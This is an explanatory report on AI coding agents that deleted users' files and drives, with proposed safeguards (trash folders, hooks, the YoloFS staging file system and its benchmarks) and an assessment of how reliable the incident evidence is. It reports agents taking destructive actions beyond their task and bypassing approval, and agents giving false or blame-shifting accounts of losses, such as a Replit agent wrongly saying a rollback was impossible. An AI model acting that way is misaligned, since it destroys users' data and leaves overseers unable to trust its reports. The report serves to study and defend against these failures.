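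Sync can also leave a computer without the contents of a file. To save space, iCloud may replace a document with an empty placeholder and download the contents only when someone opens it. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, copied such placeholders with `cp -a` and then ran `rm -rf` on the originals. The copies contained 0 bytes, and the user lost 110 sensitive legal documents. Comparing the sizes of the two folders before the deletion would have revealed the problem.

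Git does not record files outside the repository or files the user has told it to ignore, and it keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, that `rm` can delete. David_Alves had made recent commits, but the agent deleted the Git folders as well. The undo features in coding agents are also limited, since they generally cover edits by the built-in tools but not deletions by shell commands.

### Moving files to a trash folder

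The easiest way to make an agent's deletions reversible is to have it move files instead of deleting them. ThreatDown's *Digital forensics* explains that when a person sends a file to the Recycle Bin, Windows changes only the record of the file's location. The contents stay in place and still count as in use, so new files cannot overwrite them and TRIM does not erase them.

Command lines can do the same. `gio trash build` works on most Linux desktops, and recent versions of macOS have a `trash` command. PowerShell has no such command of its own, but it can use a function from Microsoft's .NET library:

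`Add-Type -AssemblyName Microsoft.VisualBasic; [Microsoft.VisualBasic.FileIO.FileSystem]::DeleteDirectory('D:\gallery\cache', 'OnlyErrorDialogs', 'SendToRecycleBin')`

The agent could also move the folder to an ordinary directory on the same drive, which is as quick as renaming it. It should create a new, dated directory each time. Otherwise a second file called `notes.txt` could overwrite the first, as happened to the 883 images.

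Moving files to a trash folder instead of deleting them also fails safely in the worst cases. Windows cannot move the root of a drive into a folder on that drive, and Linux cannot move a home directory into a trash folder inside it, so a mistaken `\` or `~` would produce an error. A wildcard such as `~/*` would still move everything it matched, but the user could move it back.

A rule to use a trash folder works only if the agent follows it and doesn't empty the trash when the drive fills up. A hook, which is a script that the harness runs before each tool call, can help get the agent to follow the rule. After the July 2026 wipe, Aleksey_Nm wrote hooks that block commands to delete a drive's root, a folder the shell is working in, or a path with a backslash just before its closing quotation mark. They prompt the user about every other deletion. When they block a command, they send the agent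 a short policy on safe deletion, which could also include an instruction to use a trash folder. The hooks match the command's text, so they have the same weaknesses as other filters, and Cursor runs the command anyway if the script crashes.

### Giving the agent a copy of the project

Containers and separate user accounts limit how much a user has to restore, because they can keep the agent away from everything except the project.

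If the user mounts the real project folder in the container, the agent's `rm -rf *` deletes the real files. Copying the folder in instead keeps the original intact, so deletions are reversible until the user brings the results back. The copy takes up disk space and adds a step at the end, which gives the user a chance to notice missing files.

Windows users can more simply limit the damage from the quoting fault by giving the project its own drive letter. `subst P: D:\gallery` makes the folder appear as drive P:. If the agent's shell works on P:, a misquoted `rmdir /s /q \` should delete only the contents of `D:\gallery`. A harness that converts P: back to the original path would remove this protection, but users can check for that first by running `cd` in the agent's shell.

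### How YoloFS works

Staging extends the working copy to the whole computer. The agent sees its changes as if they had happened, but the real files stay the same until the user accepts them. OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, does this by placing a writable layer over a read-only original. Zhong and colleagues found it a poor fit for agents because renaming a file can mean copying all its contents, and a single layer does not show which command made which change. Adding a layer for each command slows the system down, and in their tests OverlayFS failed at about 50 layers.

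They built their own file system, YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the existing one. It has three main parts:

- **Staging:** YoloFS puts new and changed contents in a separate store and keeps a map of what the agent should see at each path. A path can lead to a staged file, to a real file (possibly under another name) or to nothing. Every change to the map also goes into a journal.
- **Snapshots and travel:** after each command, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier marker, which the paper calls travel. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can reverse a mistaken return.
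- **Progressive permission:** each path has one of five policies: allow, ask, ask before writing, read-only or deny. Folders pass their policy on to their contents unless a more specific rule applies. The user can change the rules while the agent is working.

Only the user can commit the staged changes to the real files or discard them by aborting the session. The agent can't approve its own requests or change its own rules.

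### rm -rf ~/ in YoloFS

Suppose that alice's home directory contains `notes.txt`, a folder of photos and the project the agent is working on. By default, YoloFS asks before an agent accesses the home directory but lets it work freely in the project. If the agent runs `rm -rf ~/`, the design leads to the following steps:

1. The harness hands the command to YoloFS, which starts it with its own view of the file system as the root. The shell replaces `~/` with `/home/alice/` as usual.
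2. `rm` lists the home directory. Listing needs no permission.
3. `rm` tries to delete `/home/alice/notes.txt`. YoloFS pauses it and shows alice the path, the operation and the name of the program.
4. If alice refuses, `rm` gets an error and tries the next file, which brings up another request. She can stop this by denying access to the whole home directory. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* describes setting a rule on a parent folder as a common pattern. If she does not answer, YoloFS eventually refuses.
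5. If she allows access to everything, YoloFS marks each path as absent and adds a deletion to the journal. The agent can no longer see `notes.txt`, but the real file is still on the drive.
6. `rm` also deletes the project, without any request, because the project has its own rule. YoloFS stages these deletions too.
7. When the command ends, the agent receives a list of the deleted files. It can travel back to the snapshot before `rm`, which restores the files in its view and keeps its earlier work.
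8. If the agent carries on regardless, alice still sees the deletions when she runs `yolo review`. `yolo abort` leaves her real files as they were before the session.

The request in step 3 names the real file about to be deleted, however the command was written, even if the target came from an empty variable. The real file system never frees any space, so TRIM is not involved.

Aborting discards the session's useful work along with the wipe, so alice would do better to have the agent travel back first. If she runs `yolo commit` without reading the review, YoloFS carries out the deletions.

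YoloFS would also have protected the 883 images. Each rename in the faulty loop would have changed only the map and the journal, leaving all the originals in place.

### Tests with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. A code formatter deleted documentation, for example, and a packaging command deleted the source code. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. The agent could read the harmful script directly in some tasks, while in others the damage came from a chain of scripts or a compiled program with no source code. Nobody told the agent to look for damage.

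| Setup | Agent undid the damage | Decision left to the user | Damage done | Command never ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

In the eight successful cases, the list of changed files alone made the agent suspicious. After a code-checking command removed two files, the agent reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and restored an earlier state.

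In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them because they seemed to belong to the task. A deployment script copied the source folder to a new location and deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal behaviour. An installer replaced the project's settings with defaults, and a repair program reset two configuration files. All these changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

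YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts this as 11 out of 11 for YoloFS and none for Codex, which is generous to YoloFS because Codex also left the decision to the user by asking to run each command outside its sandbox. The real difference is that Codex's prompt showed a harmless-looking command, whereas YoloFS's review would have listed the deleted files. The test did not measure whether people read that list, and approval fatigue could also affect a long review.

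None of the 11 tasks involved a wiped home directory or drive, so the steps for `rm -rf ~/` are based on the design rather than a test. An agent should recognise that command as a mistake more easily than a reset configuration file, because hardly any programming task would involve deleting someone's photos.

### Routine tasks and overhead

A second test measured whether YoloFS interferes with simple file operations. Each of its 112 tasks was a single operation, such as copying, moving or deleting a file, inside or outside the project. A program answered the prompts, choosing to allow the action and not be asked again whenever that option was available.

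| Setup | Tasks completed | User prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

With YoloFS, tasks inside the project needed no prompts, and tasks outside it needed an average of 0.9. Codex did as well on both measures, so the case for YoloFS depends more on its ability to undo changes than on convenience. Longer sessions might give different results, because each of these tasks needed only about one command.

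YoloFS was nearly as fast as ext4, the ordinary Linux file system underneath it. Read and write times for a 1 GB staged file were within 2% of those on ext4. In a longer test that involved building and editing the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

### Where YoloFS does not work

YoloFS supports only Linux kernel versions 6.8 and 7.0, the defaults in Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. It could not have protected Tassos's D: drive, the Cursor users affected by the Windows quoting fault, or the Mac users who lost their home directories. WSL2 runs a kernel that Microsoft builds, so it is not an easy workaround. So far, YoloFS works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI. The paper describes no integration with Cursor, which rediron78 was using on Ubuntu when it deleted a home directory.

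Aborting the session reverses only changes to files, so it does not restore a database that an agent deleted on a server or take back a password the agent sent to someone.

For other systems, the nearest equivalent may be AgentVFS, a Tsinghua University project that Zhong and colleagues cite as ContextFS. It can save a project's state and restore it later, and its documentation lists support for macOS and for Windows through the add-on WinFsp. But it mounts only a project, not the whole computer. A misquoted `rmdir` that starts at the root of D: would still delete everything on the drive outside that project, and AgentVFS would have no saved state from which to restore those files.

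## How far the reports establish what happened

Identifying which safeguard would have prevented a wipe requires knowing what caused it, and the published evidence of causes varies widely. A database holds the command and its output for Cursor's June 2026 wipe, but nearly everything known about the command in the Antigravity wipe comes from the agent that ran it.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for a command falls into four grades, from strongest to weakest:

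1. **A stored command with its output and timestamps.** The harness saves these while it works, so nobody has to remember or interpret anything. The output can also show that the command reached the files that disappeared.
2. **A command the user pasted into a post.** Readers depend on the user to have copied the right line, and forum software can remove backslashes from it. Without the output, another command may have done the damage.
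3. **A user's reconstruction.** The user works backwards from the missing files. In *CRITICAL BUG*, for example, the user blamed a "Path Parsing Failure" but described the command only as "rmdir or equivalent".
4. **The agent's account of itself.** The model generates this after the event, usually in reply to an upset user.

| Case | Grade | Best published evidence of the command | Still uncertain |
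|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, C: drive, June 2026 | 1 | Stored command, output and log times | The exact line cmd.exe received |
| Cursor, D: drive, July 2026 | 1 | Command, output, exit code and the drive's change journal | The exact line cmd.exe received |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | 1 | Session log | Why the files went to `C:\` |
| Cursor, home directories, May and June 2025 | 2 | Command in each user's post | Why the model targeted `~/` |
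| Cursor, F: drive, October 2025 or later | 2 | Four commands in the user's post, without output | Which command emptied the drive |
| Claude Code, Mac, December 2025 | 2 | Command that Claude quoted from the user's log | Why the model added `~/` |
| Claude Code, WSL2, October 2025 | 3 | Error messages, without the command | The command itself |
| Antigravity, D: drive, November 2025 | 4 | The agent's messages and a command in press reports | Whether the model or a later step supplied the wrong path |

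The grades cover the evidence for the command, not the evidence for the loss of files. Tassos's video is better evidence that his drive was empty than the agent's messages are of why it was empty. Gupta had a full session log and still concluded, with help from AI, that Gemini CLI had destroyed files that he later found.

### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

When a user asks what went wrong, the model generates an answer from the text of the session. This text contains the user's messages, the model's tool calls and whatever the harness returned. It may not contain the cause:

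1. The model generates a deletion command.
2. A shell may change the command's target, but the model does not see the changed version.
3. The deletion finishes, often without printing anything.
4. The user writes that the drive is empty, which may be the model's first sign of a problem.
5. The model generates an explanation that fits the complaint and the earlier text.

An agent's explanation of a wipe can sound equally specific whether or not the session contains any evidence for it. Antigravity's first message to Tassos called the wipe "a critical failure on my part". After he replied that everything was gone, the next message said the system had "critically mishandled" the command. Audience Intelligence's *Clear the cache* calls this shift of blame from the agent to the system an alibi, while accepting that language models have no intentions.

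Another Antigravity user, Saw_Moe, posted a message in which the agent wrote that it had wiped the web app's whole directory while trying to delete a "conflicting [id] folder". It attributed the wipe to a `cmd /c "rd /s /q"` command that had run for over 16 minutes and "went rogue". The folder name and the form of the command are useful clues because both also appear in better-documented Windows wipes. However, "went rogue" doesn't explain the failure, and the message omits the path passed to the command, which a reader would need to work out what happened.

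Readers also can't judge the damage from the tone of an agent's apology. In the frontpage copy of the discussion about Gupta's case, antonvs reported that Gemini would begin replies with "You are absolutely right. My apologies" even when antonvs had typed nothing since the first prompt.

Agents can also overstate a loss. Gemini CLI told Gupta, "I have lost your data", but the files were probably in the root of his C: drive. After Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025, it told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*, the rollback worked. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account. A user who believes such a message may give up on files that still exist, or overwrite them by starting again.

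### What a model can learn from a log

Commenters in the frontpage thread disagreed about whether to ask an agent for its reasons. chowells argued that a model has no access to its own reasoning and only imitates how a person might answer. As a test, nullc suggested writing a false session history, asking the model why it took the actions it described, and watching it invent reasons.

gpm replied that the model can still read the session, including parts that some products hide from the user. It can therefore notice that the harness cut off a command's output or never reported a failure. gpm also posted an example in which Claude deleted a whole source file while removing an unused function, then wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and restored it without being told.

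A model can find a command in a log, but the log does not record why the model generated it. Asking an agent for the exact tool call and the unedited output is therefore more useful than asking why it deleted the files.

The December 2025 case shows the difference. In the explanation that Willison quoted, Claude introduces the command with the words "Looking at your log" and refers to "the Claude Code instance" that had run it. It was examining a record, and its answer contains three claims of unequal strength:

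- The log contained `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The user could confirm this with a text search.
- `~/` meant the home directory. This follows from the shell's rules.
- The agent included it "accidentally". Nothing in the command shows this.

The quotation does not include the log, so outsiders still have to trust that Claude copied the line correctly, though that requires much less trust than accepting an agent's diagnosis of a fault it never saw.

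### How details change in retelling

*Clear the cache* states that Tassos lost exactly 847,293 files. It gives no source for the number, and no other account of the case appears to contain it. The count is possible, since a deletion as fast as Cursor's in July 2026 would remove that many files in less than three minutes. But an exact count requires a list made before the wipe or a record such as the drive's change journal, and nobody has published either for his drive, so the number should not be treated as evidence.

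The same Audience Intelligence article has other errors. It dates a database deletion at the company PocketOS to April 2025, although its source list cites a news report from April 2026. It also says Tassos would use Antigravity again without Turbo, but The Register's article, as copied in the AI Incident Database, quotes him saying he didn't think he would.

Some reports get small technical details wrong or change quotations. BestHub's *When Google's AI IDE Wiped an Entire Hard Drive* gives the command as `rmdir /q D:\`, which would have deleted nothing because it lacks `/s`. Most accounts quote the agent's reply as beginning "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that", but Fudzilla quotes it as "No, you did not permit me to do that".

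News coverage also changed how the users were described. TechRadar calls Tassos a developer, and LatestLY calls Gupta a software developer, although Gupta had said he was not one. Readers may hold a developer more responsible, because they may expect a professional to recognise a dangerous command.

Gupta's case also led to a post titled *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, which accused Gemini of deleting a folder called "Claude-code-experiments" because it was named after a competitor. Gupta's folder had the same name, and the poster later admitted that the deletion had not happened on their machine.

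### Entries in incident databases

The AI Incident Database has entries for the Gemini CLI and Antigravity cases. Both have "reportedly" in the title and describe the companies and systems involved as "alleged". The Gemini CLI entry is based on one press article, and its editor's notes link to Gupta's GitHub issue and a "purported record" of his session. The Antigravity entry, *Incident 1433* (2026), lists two articles, which doesn't mean there were two independent witnesses, and links to the Reddit post.

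Software has since classified both incidents as unintentional failures caused by an AI system's "lack of capability or robustness". The labels describe how the articles present an event, not the findings of an investigation. The AI Incident Database's newer Japanese copy of the Gemini CLI entry, *インシデント 1178*, includes the classification but still describes the files as permanently lost.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news reports. The AI-generated summary in its entry *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines Gupta's case with a separate security flaw and says Google issued urgent patches. A reader could wrongly conclude that Google had found and fixed the cause of Gupta's data loss.

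### How the 290-report study was made

Zhong and colleagues collected the broadest evidence, 290 public reports dated February 2024 to March 2026: 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 forum threads, 18 blog posts and 11 entries from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They excluded duplicate reports of the same event and destructive actions that the user had explicitly requested.

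The list still contains some duplicates. It includes both Tassos's Reddit post and a security blog's analysis of the same wipe, and three other entries describe one fault in version 3.20.0 of Cline, another coding agent. But a single entry about Codex mentions at least eight more users with similar losses. The total therefore counts reports, not wipes or distinct faults. Gupta's issue is not on the list, and the paper does not explain why.

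The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, which let them compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed its output and refined the definitions, but the paper gives no rate of agreement.

They measured impact only in the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Each row below also leaves out reports where the answer was unknown, so its denominator is 207 or fewer:

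| Question | Share of reports with a known answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files 44%, deleted 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Was there harm outside the project? | Yes 42%: system files 15%, user files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Permanent loss 40%, substantial effort 29%, easy 31% |

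The paper describes the 11% as agents that "actively lie", for example by inventing recovery steps. The 83% probably overstates how quickly people notice, because people who never discover a missing file don't report it. Readers also can't tell from the table what share of the reports were home-directory wipes, because the deletion and user-file rows count different things.

For causes, the denominator is all 290 reports:

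| Source of the problem | Reports | Causes within it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 (58%) | Wrong action 130, instructions not followed 56, instructions planted by an attacker 21 |
| Harness | 218 (75%) | Failed protections 147, rigid policies 130 |
| User review | 105 (36%) | Automatic approval 80, uninformative prompts 31 |

The categories overlap, and each report has an average of 1.7 sources of failure. For instance, Cursor's January 2026 wipe of a D: drive is attributed to both the model, for faulty quoting, and the harness, because its deletion protection did not cover the shell.

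The famous wipes are unusual even among reported failures, because quoting faults and unescaped tildes fall under "incorrect tool use", which has only 27 reports (9%). More often, the model pursued the wrong goal (76 reports) or did more than the user had asked (50).

The 290 reports include 83 flaws with no demonstrated impact, such as a harness that keeps asking for permission the user has already given. The 75% figure for harnesses therefore does not mean that they caused three-quarters of the losses.

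The labels also depend on what each report claimed. The one-line entry for Tassos's wipe attributes it to a quoting bug and says `SafeToAutoRun` bypassed approval, though neither has been established. The entry for Wolak's wipe includes the caveat that the logs did not capture the exact command.

### Why the counts cannot rank products

The totals cannot show which product is safest without a count of sessions. Two agents might each wipe a drive once in 100,000 sessions. If one runs ten million sessions and the other one million, the first will cause about 100 wipes and the second about 10, even though the risk per session is the same.

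The study has 97 reports about Claude Code, 61 about Codex, 37 about Cursor, 32 about Gemini, 28 about Copilot and 35 about eight other harnesses. These figures partly reflect where people complain, since a collection that draws mostly on GitHub tends to find more problems with products whose users report them there. Of the 97 Claude Code reports, 85 are GitHub issues. Only 2 of the 37 Cursor reports are GitHub issues, and 18 come from Cursor's own forum.

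The reports also don't show whether wipes became more common. Thirty of the 85 Claude Code issues have numbers between 34,095 and 35,183, a narrow range near the end of the collection period. The other 55 are spread over the roughly 34,000 numbers before it. Such a sharp increase more likely comes from how the researchers searched than from a sudden change in the agent.
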